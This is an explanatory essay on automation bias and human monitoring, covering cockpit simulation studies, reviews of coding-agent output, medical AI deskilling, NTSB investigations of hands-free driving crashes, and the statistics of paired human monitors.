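| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 65% | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

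The unaided students seem to have done surprisingly well on the six unannounced events, given that they got 18% of the 88 ordinary ones wrong. This may be partly because any button press counted as noticing one of the six, while only the right button counted for the 88. But the same rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between 41% and 3%.

Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain the errors very well, because the students who used it guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right about 94% of the time. Those who made more errors agreed more strongly that the aid improved their accuracy and let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. But they answered those questions after using the aid, so they may just have been describing how they had used it.

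It is also unclear how the aided students used the attention they saved. They tracked the moving target no better than the unaided students and rated the job as equally difficult.

### The engine fire that wasn't there

Students with ten minutes' practice might be unusually willing to follow instructions on a screen. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested professional pilots, who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire.

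Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

The pilots seem to have believed they had followed their own rule. Mosier (2009) reports in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that they remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and cited them to justify the shutdown, although none of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory.

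The pilots may have glanced at the panel and seen what they expected, or they may have filled in the missing signs later, when asked to explain themselves. Questions asked after the flight can't show which happened. Either way, the memories count against the idea that they knowingly overruled normal readings, because pilots who had done that would probably remember the readings as normal.

The pilots' own questionnaire answers contradict one possible defence of the shutdown, that an engine fire is dangerous and an aircraft can fly without one of its engines. The experiment couldn't show how often pilots would make the same mistake without an automated alert. In a separate study mentioned by Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

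Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. In a 2007 study by Mosier and others, pilots who met conflicting information took longer and checked more of it, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and made worse diagnoses.

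The display can make checking even harder. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed in mountains near Strasbourg. Its crew are thought to have intended a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the mode they were using, the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. The computer correctly followed the setting the crew had entered. But Mosier points out that the cockpit looks very similar with either setting, so a crew glancing at it could easily conclude that everything was in order.

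### Three ways to follow wrong advice

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three mechanisms behind commission errors. People may not look at the contrary evidence, may look at it without taking it in, or may take it in but give it too little weight.

An experimenter who records only the final decision can't tell these apart. Manzey and colleagues used a simulation that also records where people look for evidence. Participants supervise a space capsule's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, an aid displays a diagnosis, such as a leaking valve. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, but each stays hidden until they click on it, and then appears for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two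 to four readings to verify, so the clicks show whether a participant gathered enough evidence before accepting the answer.

| | Opened the necessary readings? | Noticed the contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No | No |
| Looking without taking it in | Yes | No |
| Giving it too little weight | Yes | Yes |

Researchers can fill in the middle column from the clicks. For the last column, they have to find out what people noticed, and the pilots' false memories show how unreliable people's answers can be.

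In two earlier studies with this task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened the readings they needed, and they generally hadn't verified the aid's earlier diagnoses either. Only a minority of those who had checked everything still made the error. Not looking at the readings therefore seems to be the most common mechanism, although the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues suggested that all three occur.

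Skitka reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In the flight simulation, students might have seen the gauges but trusted the aid more than the readings. To test this, she described the readings to students so that they didn't have to look for them. Seventy students imagined flying a two-engined aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was failing, while the gauges showed that it was engine 2. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each of which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

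When the gauges and the computer were equally reliable, people on average favoured neither, which suggests that they don't give a computer's evidence extra weight. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Similar stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor produced averages of −0.01 and 0.04. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they don't look for other evidence, so omission and commission errors are much the same failure.

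That goes a little further than the results support. An average near zero can hide people who lean in opposite directions, and in the aircraft story the scores clustered on either side of zero. The stories also stated how reliable each source was. No cockpit displays this, so a pilot has to guess how far to trust a gauge and may favour the computer as a result.

Another of Skitka's experiments with the flight simulation suggests that the two errors differ. Students who had learned about both errors in training followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Perhaps an instruction on the screen reminds people to check it, and they get no such reminder when an event is unannounced.

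A rival explanation is that people prefer to act when in doubt. In the reactor story, people tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, whether the computer or the gauges, and more strongly if doing nothing might endanger health. In the flight simulation, wrong instructions always told the student to do something, so some of the 65% may reflect this preference, which a gauge could have triggered just as well.

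Perceptual shortcuts can account for two of the three mechanisms. Not opening a reading is a shortcut in looking, and seeing an engine fire on a normal panel is a shortcut in recognising. The third mechanism, giving evidence too little weight, is an error of judgement made after perceiving everything correctly, so better displays or more frequent glances would do little to prevent it.

### Doctors and software that finds disease

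Both errors are possible in medicine, where software that marks suspicious areas on a scan or during an examination can miss a tumour or mark healthy tissue. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied a health-care alerting system, warned that calling doctors' errors "over-reliance" can misidentify the causes and lead to remedies that don't work.

The cases that software misses may also be hard for people, so a doctor who misses a faint tumour after the software failed to mark it might have missed it anyway. To attribute the miss to the software, researchers need doctors who read the same cases without it, just as Skitka and her colleagues needed students without an aid. To measure commission errors, they also have to include wrong advice on purpose and know the right answer.

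*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports on a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several centres that introduced AI software to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the software, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards.

The fall is large, about a fifth of the original rate, and it occurred in real examinations. But the study was observational. Gan and Gan note that the patients could have differed between the two periods, or that the doctors could have been just as skilled but put in less effort when they worked without the software. The study also didn't measure how often doctors accepted a wrong answer. It is indirectly relevant to that question because a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas is less able to notice when the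 software has missed one.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment on people reviewing an AI agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. Before submitting a function, they had to run automatic checks and get a pass. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

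In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others it was wrong and failed the checks, which also displayed a comment about the problem. In the remaining two it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants could find these silent defects only by reading the code, thinking through the requirements or writing a suitable test.

One task was to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

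Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers coded everything they did, which shows where the other attempts ended.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
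| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had the contrary evidence in front of them. This agrees with the life-support experiments, although participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Many reran an example or asked the agent to check its own code, which felt like verification but could not reveal the problem. In another five failures, participants seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in.

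Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that their code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Successful participants also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8, and spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading carefully during the pauses. But repairing a defect also takes time, so part of the difference could be a result of finding it.

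Visible failures appeared to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures affected people more strongly than a run of good advice did, so it would be surprising if one correct task undid the effect. Only six people contributed to those 11 tasks, and the result may not hold up.

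The experiment had no group that programmed without an agent, so it shows that people miss an agent's errors, but not that they miss more errors than they would in a colleague's code or their own. Participants fixed 8% of the hardest defects and 75% of the easiest, so the overall figure of 39% depends on which defects the researchers planted. One participant described the tasks as low-stakes and not worth much effort, which would be a fair reason to check less.

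Supervising language model agents shares several features with the cockpit experiments. Errors can be rare, and a model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, much as a false fire alert looks like a true one. Agents also ask for approval repeatedly. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one user described long sessions in which they contributed little more than "yes", "no" or a request to fix something. Each approval that does no visible harm makes the next one easier, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's model of complacency.

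Unlike people monitoring automation, code reviewers set their own pace, so research on the vigilance decrement barely applies to a ten-minute review. Reviewers also have to imagine what might be wrong before any test can reveal it, whereas the students in Skitka's simulation knew that a reading in the red zone meant trouble and only had to look. Knowledge therefore matters much more in code review, which probably explains why advanced programmers did so much better than beginners.

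### Does overseeing wear people down?

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their data come from other people's studies.

Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Chatbot users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Looks Fine to Me* then observed these habits directly, in participants who accepted code because the checks had passed.

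The paper also cites data on lasting effects. Besides the studies of fading skills mentioned earlier, these include work that links AI use to poorer recognition of abnormal patterns, and what the paper calls initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Such studies support the claim that people lose practice when they hand work to a machine. They don't show that *overseeing* the machine causes these effects, because someone who lets a model write an essay may not be overseeing anything.

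The rest of the explanation is argument. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reason that an agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anybody can read them, so users tire of the approval requests and stop paying attention to what they approve. Their judgement then weakens, so they are less able to catch the next error. Careless approvals could also reinforce the faults that people failed to notice, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Each step is plausible, and the colonoscopy figures are consistent with a loss of skill, but a convincing test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure their unaided performance at intervals.

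Gan and Gan show with a mathematical model that skills could fade even if nobody became careless. In their model, human skill and an automatic checker both supply evidence about errors. The better the checker, the less extra skill adds while the checker is working, so an organisation trying to keep costs down pays for less practice.

In a numerical illustration, replacing the least informative checker with the most informative one raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops routine practice. When the checker fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors at first, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the least informative checker. These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements, but they show that good everyday results are a poor guide to what will happen during a breakdown.

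### How much reliance is too much?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and looks for its causes in users, technical design and organisations. "Over-rely" implies that some amount of reliance would be right. Moray and Inagaki made the same point about complacency. The point is just as easy to miss with automation bias, because experiments on wrong advice draw attention to cases where relying on it was a mistake.

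The benefits of a good aid are well established. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. Aids that identified the problem considerably increased the number of correct decisions when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel contrary evidence in how the aircraft moved. Wrong aids did more harm if they also recommended what to do. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in an air traffic control simulation, where people were more accurate than when working manually if the aid was right and made more errors if it was wrong.

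People can also rely on an aid too little. In two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people using an automated aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. They must have rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice, or rejected it in cases that mattered more.

The 1999 student experiment shows how to judge reliance more fairly. A student who obeyed the aid at every event would have got 88 out of 100 right. Students without the aid averaged about 84, and students with it about 89. The aid clearly helped, but students using it scored barely higher than the aid alone would have, because they corrected about six of its 12 errors but got five of the other 88 events wrong.

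Judging by the averages, the unaided students got nearly all of those 12 events right, so the evidence was available to anyone who checked the gauges. Students with the aid could have scored well above 90 by following its correct announcements and still watching the gauges. The gap between that score and their actual one is a better measure of over-reliance than the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed, because it also counts what they gained from the aid.

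Signal detection theory can separate two reasons for accepting wrong advice. If the "signal" is that the advice is wrong, low sensitivity (d') means that the person can't tell good advice from bad, and a high criterion (c) means that they are reluctant to overrule the machine. Warning people not to trust the machine may lower c, but then they will reject more of its correct answers too. They need more evidence or more skill to reject only the wrong ones.

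Whether to look for that evidence depends on what it costs. Suppose that a share e of an agent's answers is wrong, that a check takes k minutes and catches a share q of the errors, and that each error that gets through costs L minutes of later work. Accepting every answer unchecked costs eL per answer on average. Checking costs k + e(1 − q)L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

eqL > k

We can assume that a check takes five minutes, roughly the difference in time between the successful and unsuccessful participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. We can then use the share of silent defects that each group fixed as a rough value for q.

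| Reviewer | Share of errors caught (q) | L at which checking pays, if 1 in 3 answers is wrong | L if 1 in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 57% | 26 minutes | 15 hours |
| Beginner | 17% | 90 minutes | 50 hours |

If one answer in 100 is wrong and an error takes a day's work to fix, even the advanced reviewer can reasonably skip the check. If an error would take 30 hours to fix, only the advanced reviewer should check. If it could corrupt a company's accounts, both the beginner and the advanced reviewer should check.

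The beginner's decision is reasonable for the beginner but bad for whoever appointed them to catch errors. The same calculation applies to an expert who is out of practice. As q falls, checking is worthwhile in fewer cases, so the expert checks less and gets even less practice.

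## What happens when drivers supervise partly automated cars?

Drivers have far less time to notice a problem than code reviewers do. At 75 mph a car covers 33 metres every second, so noticing one three seconds late can be as bad as missing it.

With partial driving automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed. The driver has to watch the road, notice anything the car has failed to deal with, and take over immediately. SAE International, the engineering standards body that defines the levels, accepts that a Level 2 system will not recognise some events. The car may give no warning when that happens, so the driver can't wait for one.

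Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped US highways at up to 80 mph. Its cruise control slows down for slower traffic ahead, but above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car at long range, and unnecessary braking could endanger the traffic behind. The separate emergency braking system also needs strong evidence before it activates, and Ford did not expect it to recognise a stationary car at night at highway speed.

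The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. An owner could watch the car slow down for traffic hundreds of times without learning that it might not slow down for a stopped car.

### Five seconds in San Antonio

At 9.48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, towards a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the crash, which killed the Honda's driver.

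The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated this crash together with a similar one that happened in Philadelphia eight days later. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), is unusually informative about monitoring because a camera on the steering column had tracked the drivers' eyes. In San Antonio the road was straight, dry and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had noticed it and changed lanes in time.

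The table gives the Ford driver's gaze in the last five seconds. The distances are calculated from the car's speed, which hardly changed.

| Time before impact | Looking at | For how long | Distance to the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | Central screen | 1.4 s | 167 m |
| 3.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 120 m |
| 3.2 s | Central screen | 1.6 s | 107 m |
| 1.6 s | Road | 0.4 s | 53 m |
| 1.2 s | Central screen | 1.0 s | 40 m |
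| 0.2 s | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The driver told police that he had been following directions to a charging station. The monitoring software issued a warning only after a driver had looked away for five seconds without a break, and a forward look of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. It therefore classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds.

The car had already warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, with a chime and a dashboard message. Each warning meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break, and possibly for eight. Adding these periods to the four seconds in the table, the NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road. The window should be a few seconds longer, because the first warning followed five to eight seconds of looking away, most of them more than 30 seconds before the crash. But the gaze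 data also has gaps, so the true total could be higher.

He looked at the road three times in those last five seconds. At a distance, a stopped car looks much like a moving one, and the main clue that it has stopped is how fast its image grows, an effect called looming. When he looked up 3.6 seconds before impact, the Honda would have appeared about as wide as a fingernail held at arm's length. That look lasted 0.4 seconds, during which the image grew by about an eighth. It would have grown by less than a fiftieth if the Honda had been moving at 65 mph. He could have seen the difference, but he had little time to notice a small change in such a small image.

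He also had little reason to expect a stopped car on a quiet highway. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies of how well people spot hazards in short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed no more than about 0.45 seconds to reach 80% accuracy. When only 1% of the clips contained one, people missed 57% of the hazards after a brief view. This is the low-prevalence effect again, and stopped cars in the centre lane are much rarer than the hazards in those clips.

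Drivers also tend to respond more slowly to hazards after looking away for longer. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, people driving manually took about 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds after looks of less than 1.1 seconds.

By that standard, the look that began 1.6 seconds before impact came too late to help much. The earlier look, at 3.6 seconds, was his last real chance to slow the car substantially. If he had recognised the Honda then and braked hard two seconds later, the Ford would have hit it at roughly 25 mph. According to research cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

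The NTSB blamed the driver's distraction "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. The gaze data are good evidence that he was distracted, but the overreliance is an inference from his behavior and his familiarity with the car, which he had bought new and which had covered nearly 12,000 miles. People also glance at navigation screens when they drive by hand, and each of his last three looks at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that US guidelines recommend for in-car devices.

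The two longer looks support the NTSB's view better. Someone steering by hand at that speed would have a strong reason to look up within five seconds, because the car would probably start to drift out of the lane, but BlueCruise removed that reason by doing the steering.

Fatigue is a less likely explanation. Investigators found no evidence of it, although a photograph from the monitoring camera two seconds before impact seems to show one of the driver's eyes closed and the other partly open. A single frame isn't enough to tell drowsiness from a blink, and he was still looking back and forth between the screen and the road. The crash fits the earlier finding that people monitor automation worse when another task competes for their attention. Glancing briefly at a road one expects to be clear is also a perceptual shortcut, so this case involves both a shortcut and a competing task.

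### Looking forward in Philadelphia

At 3.16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old was driving a Ford in hands-free mode at 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra without braking, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

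The monitoring software classified the Ford driver's gaze as forward for all of the last five seconds before the crash. But its photograph from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The camera was on the steering column, facing her, so it could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

Investigators seated another driver in the same position in the same model of car to test whether phone use could have gone undetected. The software treated looking at his phone as looking through the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. The driver in the crash could therefore have used a phone without setting off a warning, but the test doesn't establish whether she did. Her phone records showed no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other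 activity.

Alcohol could explain her failure to react even if she was watching the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, which may have made the impairment worse.

The shape of the road would have given her a clear view of the Elantra for about 5 seconds at 71 mph, compared with 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. Another car just ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles, so it may have hidden them for part of that time. The NTSB also concluded that at 45 mph, the car's safety systems would have been more likely to warn her sooner or reduce the impact. BlueCruise did not require drivers to switch on the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit, and the car's map still had the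 normal limit of 55 mph for that stretch.

The NTSB listed overreliance on automation in the Philadelphia crash alongside alcohol, probable phone use and speeding. Any of the other three could have led to the same crash in an ordinary car, so the crash is weak evidence that automation makes a sober driver miss a stopped car. It is good evidence that a camera tracking gaze direction can register an inattentive driver as attentive.

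### Where drivers look when the car steers

Studies of ordinary driving show whether the San Antonio driver's behaviour was unusual. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week and used its Autopilot system as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of their glance time looking at the road ahead and 13% looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their individual glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away during a cluster of glances.

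That resembles the San Antonio pattern, where drivers looked away several times in close succession, with only short looks at the road in between. Rare long looks away may matter more than the average, since a driver who usually checks the road every second can still miss a stopped car during a six-second look away. But ten people on one stretch of highway are too few to show how common such looks are, and some of the extra looking may have been curiosity about a borrowed car. Drivers may also look at the instrument panel as part of supervising the automation.

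In a 2021 study by Morando and others, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with the automation on, according to *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024). Time spent looking elsewhere therefore rose by half, from 24% to 36%. The NTSB cites studies by Reagan and others from 2021 and 2025 in which drivers also handled phones and in-car devices more when the automation was on.

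These differences don't prove that automation causes inattention. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and they may do so on easy stretches of road, where they would look around more anyway, or because they already want to read a message. Researchers can rule out these explanations by running an experiment in which they, not the drivers, decide when the automation is on.

Eddine and colleagues had 27 people drive a simulator for about ten minutes by hand and ten minutes with automation, in varying order. The road was lined with billboards showing well-known logos, and participants were given an unexpected memory test afterwards. They were more likely to look at the billboards, and to recognise the logos later, when the car had been driving itself. So they took in more of their surroundings during automated driving, including things unrelated to driving, rather than staring blankly.

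In this experiment the automation did cause the change, but the road was straight, with no traffic in the driver's lane and nothing to avoid. We don't know whether the people who remembered more billboards would also have missed more hazards.

### Watching for hazards over a longer drive

Eric Greenlee and colleagues applied the methods of vigilance research to driving in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants watched the road for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

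A follow-up experiment tested whether the decline came from too much work or too little. Sixty people, mostly students, travelled at 60 mph through fog, past cars waiting at junctions. They had to press a button when a car stuck out about 40 centimetres into their lane, a hazard that the automation could not detect. About one car in twenty did so, and each was visible for a third of a second. A car appeared every two seconds for some people and every four for others. The cars either alternated between the left and right sides of the road or appeared on either side at random.

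The drivers caught fewer hazards when the cars came faster (partial eta squared 0.22) and when the drivers couldn't predict the side (0.09). Detection also fell after the first ten minutes and then levelled off (0.15). Even in those first ten minutes, Rice Magazine reports, the success rate was at best close to 88%. The researchers concluded that the drivers were overloaded. If boredom were the problem, drivers with more to do should have performed better.

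Making the monitoring task harder led people to miss more hazards, but this doesn't fully explain why detection fell over time. If heavier demands were draining attention faster, detection should have fallen more steeply in the harder versions of the task, but the difference was not significant. False alarms also declined, which suggests that people had become more reluctant to report a hazard. They had practised on a drive where one car in ten was dangerous, with feedback after every response, and then moved to one with about half as many hazards and no feedback. The expectation theory described earlier predicts that this change would make them more cautious.

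Patricia DeLucia, one of the researchers, suggested in Rice Magazine that people may become complacent as they get used to the car driving. That is plausible on a real road, but it fits this experiment less well, because the simulated car never dealt with any of these hazards, so people had no reason to trust it to do so.

A later study by Greenlee and colleagues also tested people who drove by hand. According to Eddine and colleagues' summary, the manual drivers' performance did not change over time, whereas people supervising the automation became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. This is stronger evidence against automation because both groups were watching for the same hazards.

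McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, argue instead that long, monotonous highway drives leave people with too little to do. Both may be right about different kinds of driving, since judging a car every two seconds in fog is much harder work than sitting in a self-steering car on an empty highway at night. Greenlee's experiments are therefore better evidence about busy or difficult driving than about a quiet night on Interstate 10.

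Experiments on real roads have not settled the question. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes one that used a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac. Vigilance declined more with partial automation than in manual driving, but how much more varied considerably between the cars. That variation is a reason to be wary of any general figure for the effect of partial automation on vigilance.

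*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports another experiment, which found that automation *increased* drivers' workload. It suggests that they may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. Both experiments measured how people responded to a simple signal while driving. A slow response could mean that someone is busy watching the road or that they are barely alert, so researchers need to combine this measure with eye tracking or real hazards.

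Tiredness may also affect supervision more than it affects driving. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* found that supervising a self-driving vehicle brought out sleepiness that manual driving had hidden. Fatigue and automation may therefore not be entirely separate explanations for a missed hazard, because a tired person might stay alert enough while steering but become drowsy once the car takes over.

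### Do these systems cause more crashes?

People supervising a partly automated car look away more, and in some experiments they miss more hazards. That should lead to more crashes, unless the automation prevents at least as many as the inattention causes. To find out, researchers need to know how many crashes happen with the systems on and how far people drive with them on.

US manufacturers must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule covers crashes in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian is involved. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each.

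Tesla's total does not show that its cars are more dangerous. The NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports came from data the cars transmitted automatically. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Other crashes have probably gone unreported because nobody told the manufacturer.

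A crash with the system in use is also not necessarily a failure of monitoring. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a woman inside. The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. Since the federal probe suggests the software wasn't to blame, this may not be a case of a driver trusting a machine and failing to step in.

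But according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, on a road with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published these findings in July, so why he pressed the pedal remained unexplained. Whatever his reason, he made the car speed up himself, rather than failing to notice that the system was doing so. NHTSA's investigation of the crash is one of 46 special investigations it has opened into Tesla's driver-assistance technology over the past decade, so a count that treats all of them as missed failures would include this crash too.

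Even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate, which also requires the number of miles driven and the kind of road. Suppose that people crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in town, and that automation makes no difference. If 90% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are on highways, automated driving will have 1.3 crashes per million miles and manual driving 3.1. Automation would seem to prevent more than half of all crashes, but the difference would come entirely from the roads. A fair comparison has to match the roads, the drivers and the conditions.

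In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, avoided part of this problem by comparing whole vehicles. It studied Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017, some with Level 2 systems and some with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB, the cars with Level 2 did not have lower crash rates once the analysis controlled for other factors. The institute concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

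That result counts against claims that partial automation makes driving safer, but it doesn't show that inattention cancelled out a benefit. The comparison covered all the miles the cars travelled, and their owners may seldom have used the automation. If they used it for 10% of their miles and it raised the crash rate on those miles by 30%, the overall crash rate would rise by only 3%, which would be very hard to detect. The cars were also older than the hands-free Fords, and people may supervise a car differently when they don't have to hold the wheel.

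Distracted and drunk people also crash when they drive by hand. About three in ten US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 occurred in crashes involving alcohol impairment. To say that automation caused a particular crash, an investigator has to judge whether the same person on the same road would have looked up in time while driving by hand. The San Antonio driver probably would have, judging by his two long looks away, but the Philadelphia driver might well not have.

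Better data would help more than investigating more individual crashes. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles people drive with these systems switched on. In 2026 the NTSB closed that recommendation, classifying NHTSA's response as unacceptable, and issued new recommendations for better crash data but not for mileage reporting.

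## Does a second person catch what the first one misses?

Most of the people described so far were monitoring alone, so adding a colleague might help. Suppose the waterworks operator misses 30% of faults, and the company adds a second operator to the night shift who also misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the pair will miss only 9% of faults (30% of 30%).

Two people in the same control room are unlikely to be that independent. Let p be the share of faults that each operator misses, and r the correlation between their misses. Here r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both operators always miss the same faults. The share that both miss is

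p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent observers. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the misses coincide than they would by chance.

| Correlation (r) | Faults that both miss | Chance that the second operator misses a fault the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

If the two operators' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second operator still cuts the number of missed faults by about a third. But a manager who assumed the misses were independent would see more than twice as many as expected.

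Misses can correlate even if the operators never speak to each other. Suppose each operator misses 10% of the obvious faults and 50% of the subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each misses 30% overall. The pair misses 1% of the obvious faults and 25% of the subtle ones, or 13% overall, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Nearly all the faults that both operators miss are subtle.

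A shared display and shared expectations both make this worse. Both operators can easily overlook a pump speed in the corner of the screen. If they have worked the same quiet nights, they will both tend to look at the tank level, and both may wrongly attribute a high pump speed to a late surge in demand.

Each operator may also skip a check, assuming the other is probably doing it, which raises p, the share of faults each one misses. If their misses are independent and p rises to about 55%, the pair misses about 30% of faults (0.55² ≈ 0.3), the same as one operator working alone. If the correlation r between their misses is 0.5, this happens when p reaches 42%.

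A second person also adds false alarms. If two operators each have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, judge independently, and can each report a fault alone, the pair catches 97% of faults but raises a false alarm at 29% of normal checks. One operator could catch 93% at the same false-alarm rate by demanding less evidence, so the second person accounts only for the increase from 93% to 97%.

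### Crews and individuals in the same simulation

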